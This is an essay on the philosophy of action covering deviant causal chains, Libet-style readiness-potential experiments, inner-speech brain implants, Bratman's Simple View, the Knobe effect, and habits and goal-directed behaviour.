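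On a common but contested reading, he was asking what distinguishes actions from other movements, such as the jerk of a tickled sleeper's arm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the simplest answer to Descartes, Hobbes and Hume, who looked for the difference in the movement's cause, such as a desire or an act of will. Ryle's regress counts against acts of will but much less against desires, because nobody supposes that people have to want things voluntarily. In 1963 Davidson revived the causal answer using only desires and beliefs.

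### The reason someone acted on

Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Davidson called this pair of desire and belief a "primary reason". It shows what counted in favour of going, from Larry's point of view. Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that explaining an action meant making sense of it in this way, and that causes played no part in the explanation.

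A. I. Melden argued in 1961 that reasons could not be causes, because Hume held that a cause and its effect are logically independent, and a driver can't intentionally signal a turn without wanting or intending to signal one. Davidson replied that Hume's requirement applies to events, not to our descriptions of them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burn are still separate things.

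Davidson also gave his own argument that reasons are causes. Suppose Larry goes to Gus's shop for a haircut. Gus also sells cream soda, and Larry would like a bottle and knows he could buy one there. Either desire would make sense of his visit, but he goes only for the haircut. Davidson held that we can explain the difference only by saying that the desire for a haircut caused him to go and the desire for soda didn't. Anyone who denies that reasons are causes has to find some other difference between the reason a person acted on and a reason they merely had, a problem philosophers call Davidson's Challenge.

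The causal theory that grew out of this argument has a simple general form:

An event B (a bodily movement) is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states S₁, …, Sₙ cause B.

Defenders of the causal theory of action disagree about which mental states must cause a movement for it to be an intentional action, but since Bratman most have included an intention. In the version that Velleman named "the standard story", a desire and a belief cause an intention, which then causes the movement.

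### The climber and the pigs

Davidson himself found the best-known counterexamples. In one, a climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought that he wants this horrifies him so much that his hands shake and the rope slips through them. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they would justify, but he hasn't let go intentionally. He doesn't even seem to have performed an action.

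A movement can be caused by an intention without being an intentional action. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined a man at a party who intends to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery to begin. When the moment comes, his intention makes him so nervous that his hand trembles and the drink spills. Although his intention caused the spill, it was an accident.

In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at someone he wants to kill and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. Unlike the climber, the gunman certainly did something intentionally, since he fired the gun. But it is at least doubtful that he killed his victim intentionally, even though he intended to and his intention led to the death.

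Philosophers call these deviant causal chains. The mental states cause the right result by the wrong route, so the formula counts accidents as intentional actions. A defender of the theory has to say what the right route is without using the idea of acting intentionally, because that is what the formula is supposed to define.

### Attempts to repair the formula

Mele proposed that forming an intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. This excludes Frankfurt's robber, whose nervousness comes between his intention and the spill. But something always comes between an intention and a hand's movement, at least the signals from the brain to the muscles. Mele could say that these signals are already part of the action, but we would then need a reason to include them and exclude the nervousness. The natural reason is that a person controls his hand through the signals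 and not through nervousness, but this relies on the notion of control that we were trying to explain.

Other philosophers, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, require the movement to be sensitive to the circumstances. If the rope had been sticky, a climber who meant to drop his companion would have opened his fingers wider. If he had noticed that a latch fastened the rope to his own hips, he would have undone the latch. The nervous climber would have done neither. This seems to identify what is wrong in his case, but a little sensitivity can't be enough, since he would probably have trembled less if he had known that a second rope was holding the other man. His trembling isn't sensitive to what he would have to do to get rid of the weight.

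The pig case needs a different solution, since the gunman had perfect control over his trigger finger. Mele and Paul Moser suggested that someone brings about a distant result intentionally only if events roughly follow their plan. The gunman planned to kill his victim with a bullet, not with a stampede. If he had known about the herd and fired to start a stampede, he would have killed his victim intentionally. But if the bullet had glanced off a lamp post and then hit the victim, most people would probably still call the killing intentional, although the plan didn't include a lamp post either. Nobody has found a rule for how far events may depart from a plan, and there may not be one, because people's judgements seem to change gradually from one case to the next.

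Contrary to the causal theory, Frankfurt thought that a movement counts as an action because of what happens during it, not what happened beforehand. A person who acts guides the movement as it goes on, though this may only mean being ready to intervene. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is still under the driver's guidance. By contrast, the nervous climber can only watch as his hands open.

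Many causalists have built this point into their theories. Setiya writes that when someone acts intentionally, the desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object". This condition excludes both the climber and the robber. It also fits actions that take a long time, such as making an omelette, where the cook has to keep adjusting the heat. Davidson's examples tend to leave out such actions in favour of brief ones, such as flicking a switch.

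However, guidance may bring back the original problem if it just means that a desire goes on causing a movement in the right way. Philosophers who draw on cognitive science have tried to explain what guidance involves. Wu thinks that attention is missing in the deviant cases, while Myrto Mylopoulos and Pacherie point to a failure in the fine-grained motor intentions that specify how a movement should go. These proposals describe how guidance works in human beings, but not yet what any agent would need, including one whose body worked differently.

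The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers haven't agreed on a solution to the problem of deviant causal chains, and Davidson doubted that one was possible. *On deviant causal chains* argues that causalists don't need a general criterion for ruling such chains out. That seems reasonable if they only want to defend the claim that reasons are causes. A woman sees a clock only if the clock causes her visual experience, and it is just as hard to say how it must do so, but few people conclude that clocks don't cause experiences. Deviant cases are a bigger problem for attempts to define intentional action in simpler terms, because they show that causation by the right mental states isn't enough. The most promising additional conditions all concern the person's control over the movement.

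### Explaining by goals

Some philosophers try to answer Davidson's Challenge without appealing to causes. George Wilson and Scott Sehon have defended teleological theories, according to which we explain an action by saying what it was for. Suppose Mary eats some asparagus, which she knows is both healthy and delicious. She would have eaten it even if it hadn't been delicious, but not if it hadn't been healthy. Then she ate it for her health. Teleologists hold that these facts about what she would have done distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had, and that they depend on the goal of her action, not on any state of mind that caused it.

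This test gives the wrong result when a person has a reason in reserve. If Larry would have gone to Gus's shop for a cream soda even without wanting a haircut, he fails the test, but he may still have gone for the haircut. The teleologist can reply that we should look at the whole visit. If Gus had run out of soda, Larry would stay for the haircut anyway, and if Gus couldn't cut hair, Larry would look for another barber.

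That reply works, but it relies on the same kind of fact that defenders of sensitivity and guidance cite, namely that Larry's behaviour adjusts so as to get him a haircut. The two sides still disagree about why. A causalist says that his desire and intention keep him on course, and asks what else could. A teleologist says that explanation by goals can't be reduced to anything else.

Carl Ginet gave another non-causal answer, on which the intention that accompanies an act determines which reason the person is acting on, whether or not it causes the act. For example, Larry is walking to the shop for a haircut because, as he walks, he intends to get one by doing so. But if this intention does not influence where he walks or when he stops, it is hard to see how it explains his walking. If it does, Ginet's view begins to look like a causal theory with guidance added.

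### Whether the body has to move

Davidson wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies" and that the rest, such as a light coming on or a burglar taking fright, is up to nature. He used "move" broadly enough to cover a palace guard standing still on purpose. The guard is at least using his muscles. A committee member who stays silent when the chair asks for objections to a motion needn't use any, but she may still be letting it pass intentionally.

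In *The Principles of Psychology*, James described a patient who had lost the feeling in his arm. With the patient's eyes closed, a doctor held the arm down and told him to raise it. When the patient opened his eyes, he was surprised that the arm hadn't moved. James was interested in how people know they have moved, and he thought they rely on sensations from the limb. Later philosophers have asked what the patient did. He didn't raise his arm, but he tried to and thought he had succeeded.

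A bodily movement seems to be an intentional action when the person tried to make it. Jennifer Hornsby, a British philosopher, argued in *Actions* (1980) that people try whenever they act, even when they succeed easily. Suppose a nurse wrongly believes that a healthy visitor's arm is strapped to her chair, and expects the visitor to try to raise it and fail. The visitor then raises her arm. The nurse was wrong about the strap but right that the visitor would try. The nurse's false belief can't have made the visitor try, so the visitor would have tried without it. We rarely say that people "try" to raise their arms, but only because the word suggests that they might fail.

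Hornsby concluded that actions are tryings. When the visitor raises her arm, her action is an event of trying that causes her muscles to contract and her arm to go up. It takes place inside her body, before any movement an onlooker could see. This answers Wittgenstein's question directly, because the trying is left over when we subtract the arm's going up. James's patient had only the trying.

An unwelcome consequence is that nobody ever sees an action, only its effects. A defender might reply that we can see things by seeing their effects, as we see a mouse run under a rug by seeing the rug move. A more basic objection is that the argument about the nurse shows only that "she tried" is true of both the visitor and the patient, not that both went through the same kind of inner event, to which the visitor's arm added a movement. Critics of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls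 "additive" conceptions of action would say that we understand the patient's case only as an arm-raising that went wrong, so we shouldn't explain a successful arm-raising as the patient's case plus a movement.

Schutz's classification doesn't cover the patient. He had a project and intended to carry it through, so he wasn't phantasizing. He wasn't working, because his body didn't move. He wasn't carrying out a covert performance, because a person can't complete the act of raising an arm in thought. A category of attempted working would cover his case, and would matter a good deal to people whose bodies no longer move as they intend.

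### Libet's clock

In 1965 Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that negative voltage, measured at the scalp, slowly builds up before people make movements at a time of their own choosing. They called this build-up the readiness potential. It is too faint to make out reliably in a single recording, so researchers align many recordings by the moment of movement and average them.

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, compared this build-up with the moment people become aware of wanting to move. Participants made a simple hand movement whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. On other trials they used the clock to time a touch on the skin, which showed roughly how accurately people read it.

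When participants had not planned when to move, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before it. A later review, *Volition and the Brain*, puts the average onset of the readiness potential at 635 milliseconds before the movement, ranging from 225 to 1,200. On either average, the readiness potential began at least a third of a second before the average reported urge. Libet and his colleagues took the onset of the readiness potential to be the point at which the brain initiates the act. Since a cause can't come after its effect, they concluded that conscious intention doesn't initiate such movements.

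This threatens the causal theory less than people often suppose. Before the clock started, the participants had agreed to move their hands. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that they had consciously decided what to do, and that only their awareness of exactly when to do it lagged behind. In Bratman's terms, each already had a plan with only the timing missing. A causalist can say that this earlier intention caused the movement, whatever determined the timing.

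The reported times are also less reliable than they look. Participants have to match a vague inner event with the position of a moving spot, and *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* (2022) reports that the clock's settings affect the times they give. Since participants report after they have moved, they may also remember the urge as closer to the movement than it was. But even if we ignored the clock, the readiness potential would still begin well before the movement, so a lot depends on what that potential is.

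### Noise and a threshold

Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that most of the build-up comes from the constant rise and fall of activity in the brain's motor areas, not from preparation. If a person is ready to move but has no reason to move at one moment rather than another, a chance rise may carry this activity over the threshold at which a movement follows.

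They used a leaky stochastic accumulator, a kind of model that psychologists already applied to other decisions. At each small step of time Δt, the activity x changes as follows:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + (I − k·x(t))·Δt + c·ξ·√Δt

Here I is a constant input representing the general instruction to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a random number drawn at each step, and c sets the size of the noise. Without noise, x would level off at I/k. If I/k is slightly below the threshold, x will hover around I/k until a run of random increases carries it over the threshold.

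Averaging then turns these random runs into a smooth curve. If someone recorded the water level at a harbour wall on a choppy day, but kept only the few seconds before each wave that splashed over, the average of those recordings would rise steadily towards the splash, although the sea had been rising and falling the whole time. In the same way, researchers who look only at the seconds before a movement will find that activity rises on average, because they have selected the occasions on which it rose.

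Schurger and his colleagues repeated Libet's task and chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before moving. With those settings fixed, the model also reproduced the shape of the average readiness potential in 14 people, accounting for 96% of its variation from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement. This is better evidence for the model than if they had adjusted the settings to fit the curve itself.

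They then tested a prediction with a second task, *Libetus interruptus*, in which a click sometimes sounded at a random moment and participants had to press the button at once. If activity fluctuates all the time, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. The fastest third of responses should therefore follow a slow build-up that started before the click. The recordings showed this difference between fast and slow responses in the half-second before the click, when participants couldn't have known it was coming.

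On this account, the brain commits to moving only when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Participants reported feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before the movement on average. The start of the build-up is then not a decision, so Libet's gap between the brain's decision and the person's awareness almost disappears.

Even if chance fluctuations trigger the movement, the participants differ from the nervous climber, whose nerves make him do something he hasn't settled on doing. The experimenters asked the participants not to plan when to press the button, and they agreed, so their plan allows whichever moment the noise produces. They can also stop themselves until shortly before the movement. In Wu's terms, they control the pressing of the button, while its exact timing is automatic.

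The noise account is not generally accepted. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain activity varied less from trial to trial as a self-initiated action approached, which suggests that some consistent preparation also takes place. Another group searched recordings for similar build-ups at times when nobody was about to move, and found none. Models in which activity climbs steadily, at a rate that varies from trial to trial, can also reproduce the average curve. The 2012 work does establish that the early build-up need not be an unconscious decision, and Libet's argument depended on its being one.

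### Choices that matter

Nobody has a reason to flex a wrist now rather than two seconds from now. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) asked whether the readiness potential also comes before choices that people make for reasons. They showed 18 participants pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials, the charity a participant picked by pressing a key could receive $1,000 and the other would get nothing. In other blocks, both would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. A lottery decided which choices the researchers would honour.

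Participants took 2.3 seconds on average when the choice mattered and 1 second when it didn't. When it mattered, they chose the charity they had earlier rated more highly 91% of the time, compared with 52% when it didn't, which is close to chance. A readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found no clear one before the choices that mattered. They expected this result if the build-up reflects noise, since a choice made for reasons doesn't need noise to settle it.

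Showing that a signal is absent is harder than showing that it is present. In the main analysis, the data for the choices that mattered were at most about twice as likely if there was no readiness potential as if there was one, which is too weak to settle the question. With a different baseline, they were about three times as likely. The slope of the voltage in the last second gave stronger evidence of absence. It was nearly seven times as steep before arbitrary choices as before choices that mattered, although 5 of the 18 participants also showed a significant downward slope before the choices that mattered.

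Later experiments have not confirmed the pattern. In *Prevalence of a Late Readiness Potential During a Deliberate Decision-Making Task*, Blignaut and van den Heever (2022) asked people to convict or acquit one of two accused criminals. In the deliberate blocks, participants believed the cases were unsolved and their answers would help decide whether they joined a mock jury. They found readiness potentials before both deliberate and arbitrary choices, but they had filtered out slow changes in voltage, so their result concerns only the last part of the signal. Another team found no significant difference between people who played a game to save a cartoon whale and people who played a version without a goal. A third team found no significant difference between a 192-metre bungee jump and a one-metre jump, but it tested only two jumpers.

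Pech, Caspar and colleagues, including Maoz, reported a result in the opposite direction in *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025). Fifty participants chose between two options by squeezing a handgrip, and in some blocks a good choice earned them money. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded choices than before the arbitrary ones, although about half of the comparisons did not meet the team's own standard for conclusive evidence. Making the rewarded choices harder had no clear effect on the readiness potential. Participants also felt they had acted more willingly when they could earn money, and the difficulty of the choice made no difference to this feeling.

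Pech and colleagues conclude that having a goal makes an action more voluntary, but that deliberating for longer doesn't. Their participants also squeezed the handgrips harder when there was a reward, and earlier work had linked greater effort to a larger readiness potential. Some of the difference in readiness potential may therefore come from the harder squeezing. These experiments don't support the claim that important choices lack a readiness potential, but they do make it risky to draw conclusions from wrist flexing about actions such as resigning from a job or poisoning an uncle.

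### Interrupting people before they move

Some researchers interrupt people and ask what they were about to do, rather than asking them to remember an urge. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, had participants press the space bar whenever they liked after about three seconds. On roughly half the trials a tone told them not to press, and they then said whether they had been preparing to. In the 20 people whose recordings the team analysed, the build-up before the tone was no greater when they said yes than when they said no. It appeared only on trials where the tone came too late and they pressed the bar anyway. When the team combined these trials with the ones on which people said yes, awareness seemed to be accompanied by a build-up, which may explain why earlier researchers reported one.

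Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, used a more natural task. Participants had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. A beep sometimes interrupted them between words, and they then reported whether they had been about to type the next word and, if so, which. The researchers used each person's typing speed to estimate when they would have started each interrupted word. In two experiments, with 23 and 28 people, participants became more likely than not to report an intention about 1.1 and 1.3 seconds, respectively, before they would have started typing. In the second experiment, brain activity resembling a readiness potential was stronger before beeps that interrupted an intention.

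The two teams disagree about whether the signal goes with awareness, but they may have asked about different things. Someone who has just thought of "giraffe" can truthfully say that they were about to type it before their fingers move, while someone with no reason to press a space bar at any particular moment can report only a readiness to press it. Huang and colleagues' times also depend on an estimate of when an action that never happened would have happened, and the uncertainty in their first experiment ranges from 0.4 to 1.8 seconds. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the view that people only make up their intentions after they have acted, because most participants could say what they were going to type before they had typed it.

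### Speaking through a brain implant

Computers can now supply movement that some people with paralysis can't produce themselves. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Three had motor neurone disease (ALS) and one had suffered a stroke. Three could still make sounds, though strangers couldn't understand them. The fourth, participant T17, breathed with a ventilator and could move only his eyes.

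Earlier speech implants required users to attempt to speak, which is tiring for people who have little control of their breath and lips. Kunz and colleagues tested whether they could decode words that people only said in their heads. Inner speech produced a weaker version of the same pattern of brain activity as attempted speech. When three of the participants imagined saying sentences built from 50 words, the system got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong. For the two of them who tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the error rate was between 26% and 54%.

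The patterns for attempted and inner speech also differed consistently along what the researchers call a "motor-intent" dimension. T17 showed the difference too, although he produces no visible movement in either case. James's patient and Hornsby's argument left it uncertain whether trying to move is anything more than imagining the movement, but in these four people the two differed measurably. This counts against the idea that a person whose body stays still can only have been imagining, though it doesn't prove that successful actions contain the same inner event.

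However, activity in the motor cortex doesn't by itself show that anyone is doing something. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* (2023) found that a signal of motor preparation comes before people produce a speech sound in their heads, and suggests that inner speech may be "a kind of action". But Kunz and colleagues could also tell from one participant's motor cortex, with 92% accuracy, which of seven words she was hearing, even though hearing a word isn't an act of speech.

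Suppose that T17 attempts to say "I'm cold" and a computer voices the words. Schutz required "working" to involve bodily movement, so on a strict reading T17 has only thought something. Yet he has told the nurse that he is cold, and he can no more take it back than if he had used his mouth. Schutz could count T17's brain activity as bodily movement, but then silent arithmetic would also be working, and the distinction between covert and overt would disappear. It seems better to drop the requirement. Schutz wanted to single out projects that a person intends to carry out in the outer world and does carry out there, and using muscles is only the usual way of doing that.

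The same example helps with the problem of deviant causal chains. The route from T17's intention to the sound is unusual, since it runs through electrodes and software, but it doesn't seem deviant. So the "right" route can't simply be the biologically normal one. Whether a route is right depends on how reliably the words follow what he is trying to say and whether he can correct them. A system that gets half the words wrong gives him much less control, and he might reasonably deny having said some of what it produced.

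An implant could also create deviant causal chains. A patient thinks her doctor is a pompous fool and would love to tell him so, but has decided not to. If the implant picked up the sentence in her head and spoke it aloud, her desire to insult him would have caused the insult, much as the climber's desire caused the rope to slip, but she would not have insulted him intentionally.

This worry has some basis, because a decoder trained only on attempted speech could pick up inner speech at better than chance. The researchers also found traces of inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. But when participants thought freely about something such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish, so the system could not decode a train of thought.

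Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. For users who attempt to speak, they trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This effectively blocked inner speech, and the decoder still handled attempted speech about as well as before, but they tested it only on recordings. For users who prefer inner speech, they added a keyword that the user has to say in their head before the system will decode anything. In live tests with one participant, the system was 98.75% accurate at detecting whether she had thought the keyword.

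The keyword gives such a user something like the fiat that Schutz said was missing from phantasy. While the system is locked, she can rehearse a sentence as often as she likes without anyone hearing it, but if she thinks the keyword and then the same sentence, she has said it. A safeguard of this kind preserves Schutz's distinction between thoughts and deeds for people who can't move, though for them the distinction depends partly on how well the software works.

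## Whether goal-directed behaviour requires intentions

A user who has to think a keyword before an implant will speak means to say whatever comes next. Most behaviour has no such step before it, as when a woman catches a ball thrown to her without warning or a cat stalks a pigeon. Two claims about such behaviour are easy to confuse. The first is that people do something intentionally only if they intend to do that very thing. The second is that behaviour is directed at a goal only if there is an intention behind it. The first could be false even if the second were true, because acting might always require some intention, but not one that matches what the person does.

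### The Simple View and the two targets

Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, called the first claim the Simple View and argued against it with three versions of a video game. The view is attractive because a man who starts his car intentionally surely intends something, and starting the car is the natural candidate.

In the first version, a skilled player guides a missile towards a target. The game is hard and she doubts that she will succeed, but she hits the target in the way she was trying to, mainly through skill. She seems to hit it intentionally, and a defender of the Simple View can say that she intended to. In the second version, she plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits only target 1. She still seems to hit it intentionally. In the third version, the two games are linked. If both missiles are about to strike, the machines shut down, so she can hit either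 target but not both. She knows this, and knows that she will be rewarded for hitting either one. She decides that the better odds from playing both games outweigh the risk of a shutdown, and again she hits target 1.

Bratman's argument is about the third version:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she must have intended to hit target 1.
3. She tried equally hard to hit target 2, with equal skill and equally little confidence. So if she intended to hit target 1, she also intended to hit target 2.
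4. She knows that she can't hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows one can't both do.
5. She isn't being irrational, because giving each game a try is a sensible strategy.

She therefore doesn't have both intentions, and by the third premise she has neither. But she hits target 1 intentionally, so the Simple View is false.

The fourth premise is the requirement in Bratman's planning theory that a person's plans be consistent. Desires don't have to be, since someone can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one.

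A defender of the Simple View might reject the first premise and say that the player intentionally hits one of the two targets, but not target 1 in particular. Bratman agreed that this would be true of someone who fired a single shot at two targets close together. But the player steers one of her missiles by watching target 1, and she stops when she sees that she has hit it.

Bratman suggested that she might instead intend, for example, to try to hit each target, or to hit each one if she can. He said that hitting target 1 is in the "motivational potential" of such an intention, meaning that she could hit it intentionally while carrying the intention out. He admitted that the phrase is a placeholder for a fuller theory. As a first step towards one, he proposed that people do something intentionally if they want to do it, intend for that reason to try, and succeed in the way they were trying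 to, through their own skill.

### Whether trying is already intending

The American philosophers Frederick Adams and Hugh McCann defended the Simple View against this argument. Adams held that people can't try to do something without intending to do it, so the player, who tries to hit each target, intends to hit each. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, sets out this reply and a related one, that having something as a settled goal is the same as intending it. If either is right, and it is rational to pursue both targets, then it is rational to intend to hit both, and the fourth premise is false.

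McCann also complained that Bratman needed too many states that resemble intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman later said that the player acts "with the intention" of hitting target 1 only in a sense that implies that she "endeavours" to hit it, not that she intends to. This distinction divides a concept that Anscombe thought was unified.

Anyone who rejects the fourth premise has to explain why it is usually irrational to intend two incompatible things. McCann's side can say that the demand for consistency is real but other considerations can outweigh it. Núñez formulates a narrower demand that McCann's side could accept. If you intend one thing, you must not also intend a second when you believe that *intending* the second would prevent the first. The player can meet this demand because she isn't confident of her aim, so she doesn't think that intending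 to hit target 2 will stop her hitting target 1. If target 2 were so easy that she was sure to hit it whenever she intended to, intending to hit it would undermine her attempt on target 1.

In *Simply, false*, Di Nucci (2009) argues that five objections to Bratman's example, including Adams's and McCann's, all fail. *Consistency Among Intentions and the 'Simple View'* (1996) holds that Bratman's argument fails but that the Simple View is probably false for other reasons.

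The dispute is partly about words. Both sides can agree that something directs each of the player's hands at its own target, and that she can pursue both targets at once. Adams and McCann call whatever directs the hand an intention, while Bratman reserves the word for a state that also rules out incompatible plans. His usage better fits how people rely on one another's intentions. A husband couldn't make plans around his wife's resignation if she were only trying to resign while also trying for a promotion.

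### The runner and the chairman

A less contrived objection to the Simple View comes from side effects. Bratman imagined a man who runs a marathon knowing that it will wear down his trainers, which are a family heirloom, and who thinks about this as he runs. The runner doesn't intend to wear them down, since he isn't looking for ways to do it, but Bratman thought he still does so intentionally.

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about cases like this, giving each person one of two stories. In one, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme and the environment suffers. The other story is the same except that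 the programme helps the environment, and the chairman says he doesn't care about that either.

Of the people who read the first story, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the second, 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends soldiers there, knowing that this will move them into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other. The results were similar, at 77% and 30%. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the two experiments gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. Mele had argued in 2001 that side effects are never intentional, but he withdrew the claim after seeing an earlier version of Knobe's paper.

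According to *The Knobe Effect*, a review of this research, other studies have found the same pattern with different stories, cultures and age groups. The explanation is less clear. Knobe suggested that people's readiness to blame may explain their readiness to say "intentionally". The two were correlated in his data, but that doesn't show which explains the other. Adams and Annie Steadman proposed that people call the harm intentional because denying it would seem to excuse the chairman. They don't dispute, as Knobe points out in a reply, that moral considerations affect how people use the word, but they doubt that this tells us much about the concept of intentional action.

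Knobe didn't ask whether the chairman *intended* to harm the environment, so the experiment doesn't test the Simple View directly. If we assume that the chairman didn't intend the harm, since he cared only about profit, then most participants' answers conflict with the Simple View. But their answers are also hard to reconcile with the view that whether an act is intentional depends only on the agent's state of mind, because both chairmen want profit, foresee the side effect and don't care about it. Richard Holton suggested that the difference is that the first chairman knowingly violates a norm, whereas the second merely happens to do what a norm recommends.

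These surveys show how people use the word "intentionally". The second claim, that goal-directed behaviour requires intentions, depends on what directs people's behaviour, which the surveys don't measure.

### Thermostats, pupils and spiders

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The thermostat's behaviour is directed at a temperature in the sense that it keeps the heating on until the room reaches that temperature. The strip controls the heating, and a person has chosen the temperature. Something that intended to keep the room warm might shut the window if the boiler failed. The thermostat can't do anything like that, so saying that it has an intention adds nothing to an explanation in terms of the strip.

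Reflexes are similar, though they occur in creatures that can also act. A person's pupils widen as the light fades, which helps the person see. Frankfurt pointed out in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that this movement has a purpose, but that a mechanism guides it rather than the person. An intention couldn't guide it directly, so a man who wants smaller pupils has to do something else, such as turn on a lamp.

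Frankfurt compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern and with the same effect because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. In the first case the spider moves its legs, and in the second the movements merely happen to it. If spiders don't have intentions, an intention to walk can't explain the difference. Frankfurt concluded that a whole creature, rather than some mechanism inside it, can guide its movements, and that this isn't unique to humans.

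A spider doesn't seem to need an intention to walk round a stone, though an intention would let it settle today where to walk tomorrow. A critic could reply that the spider must have a simple intention to get past the stone. If that means only that something inside it keeps its legs on course, then it is true that goal-directed behaviour requires intentions, but this adds little to the claim that such behaviour has a cause.

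### Tongues, habits and a rival's photograph

People also move in ways that they don't seem to intend. In *The Will* (1980), Brian O'Shaughnessy pointed out that people idly move their tongues around inside their mouths. A man may notice that he has been doing this for some time. Unlike his heartbeat, the movement is something he does and can stop when he likes. But if someone had asked him why he was doing it, he would have said that he hadn't realised he was. By Anscombe's test, the movement was therefore not intentional.

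O'Shaughnessy called such movements "sub-intentional". They are a problem for Davidson's view that an event is a person's act only if it is intentional under some description, because the man doesn't seem to have meant to move his tongue under any description. Davidson could deny that the movement is an act, but he would then have to explain why it seems so unlike a heartbeat. He could instead say that the man had an intention without knowing it, but the only evidence for that intention would be the movement it is supposed to explain.

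Tongue movements also show that activity doesn't always have a goal. If a man's tongue keeps going back to a chipped tooth, the sensation of the sharp edge directs it, but when it rolls about, it isn't directed at anything. An intention would give the man an aim and would probably make him aware of what he was doing.

Habitual actions usually serve a purpose. When a man locks his front door without thinking, the sight of the door and the feel of the key prompt each movement, and he adjusts his grip if the key sticks. Thinking about the details can make such performances worse. *Mindlessness* (Di Nucci, 2013) describes experiments in which expert golfers did worse when they concentrated on their swing than when they had to count tones from a recorder, whereas novices did better when they could concentrate. This suggests that the experts didn't need a separate intention for each part of the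 swing, not that they had no intentions, since they presumably intended to hit the ball well.

Felletti (2023) explains that habits challenge the causal theory of action because people often act from habit without having in mind what they are doing, so their beliefs, desires and intentions don't seem to play a significant role. A causal theorist can reply that these states work unconsciously. Di Nucci, in *Mind Out of Action* (2008), objects that philosophers infer these unconscious states from the needs of their theory rather than from evidence. He proposes that a person does something intentionally if and only if it is under their guidance. Frankfurt had held only that guidance makes a movement an action. Lumer examined several mechanisms of automatic behaviour and found that almost all of them produce intentional actions even by the standards of the causal theory. The exception was naturally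 acquired habits, though he thinks we can be responsible even for those.

Di Nucci's proposal gives the right result for the man at the door, who can say what he is doing and why as soon as somebody asks. But it seems too generous in other cases, and Frankfurt's weaker claim seems safer. The spider guides its legs, and O'Shaughnessy's man could have stopped his tongue at any moment, so Di Nucci's proposal would count both as acting intentionally.

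Strong emotion can also direct behaviour. In a 1991 paper, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse discussed actions people perform purely out of emotion, such as scratching out the eyes in a photograph of someone they hate. A woman who does this to a picture of her rival doesn't believe it will hurt the rival, and she isn't doing it to achieve anything else. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, uses a similar example to show that people can behave purposefully without having a purpose in mind. Hatred motivates the woman, and sight guides her scissors to the eyes rather than the frame.

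Some followers of Davidson reply that she has a reason of the ordinary kind, because she wants to scratch out the eyes and believes that this is how to do it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why she wants to. The example is stronger evidence against the idea that people always act for some further purpose than against the idea that they always have an intention. She knows what she is doing and seems to intend it, but she has no further intention in doing it. If she had planned the attack, she might have waited until she was alone or made a copy of the picture first.

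Planning adds most when the goal is far off. A spider walking round a stone gets new information at every step, but a woman who has decided to resign on Friday gets almost no help from her surroundings on Wednesday evening, and she also has to fit in with what other people are doing. She looks up her notice period because she intends to resign, though nothing in front of her prompts her to. Catching a ball needs much less planning, and Bratman left open in a footnote whether it involves an intention, although he did distinguish it from blinking at the ball.

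### Learning as a source of direction

If an intention doesn't direct the spider or the catcher, something else must. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave one account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He asked why an internal state comes to cause one movement rather than another. In a thermostat, the metal strip turns on the heating because an engineer connected it that way. Some moths dive when they hear a bat because moths wired this way survived and reproduced.

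The answer is different for a young bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. The next time it sees the same wing pattern, it keeps away. Its perception of the pattern now controls its behaviour because, in its own experience, the pattern indicated a meal that made it ill. Dretske held that when a state gets its influence in this way, what the state is about helps explain what the animal does. The bird may also be mistaken, since it will avoid a harmless butterfly that looks like a monarch.

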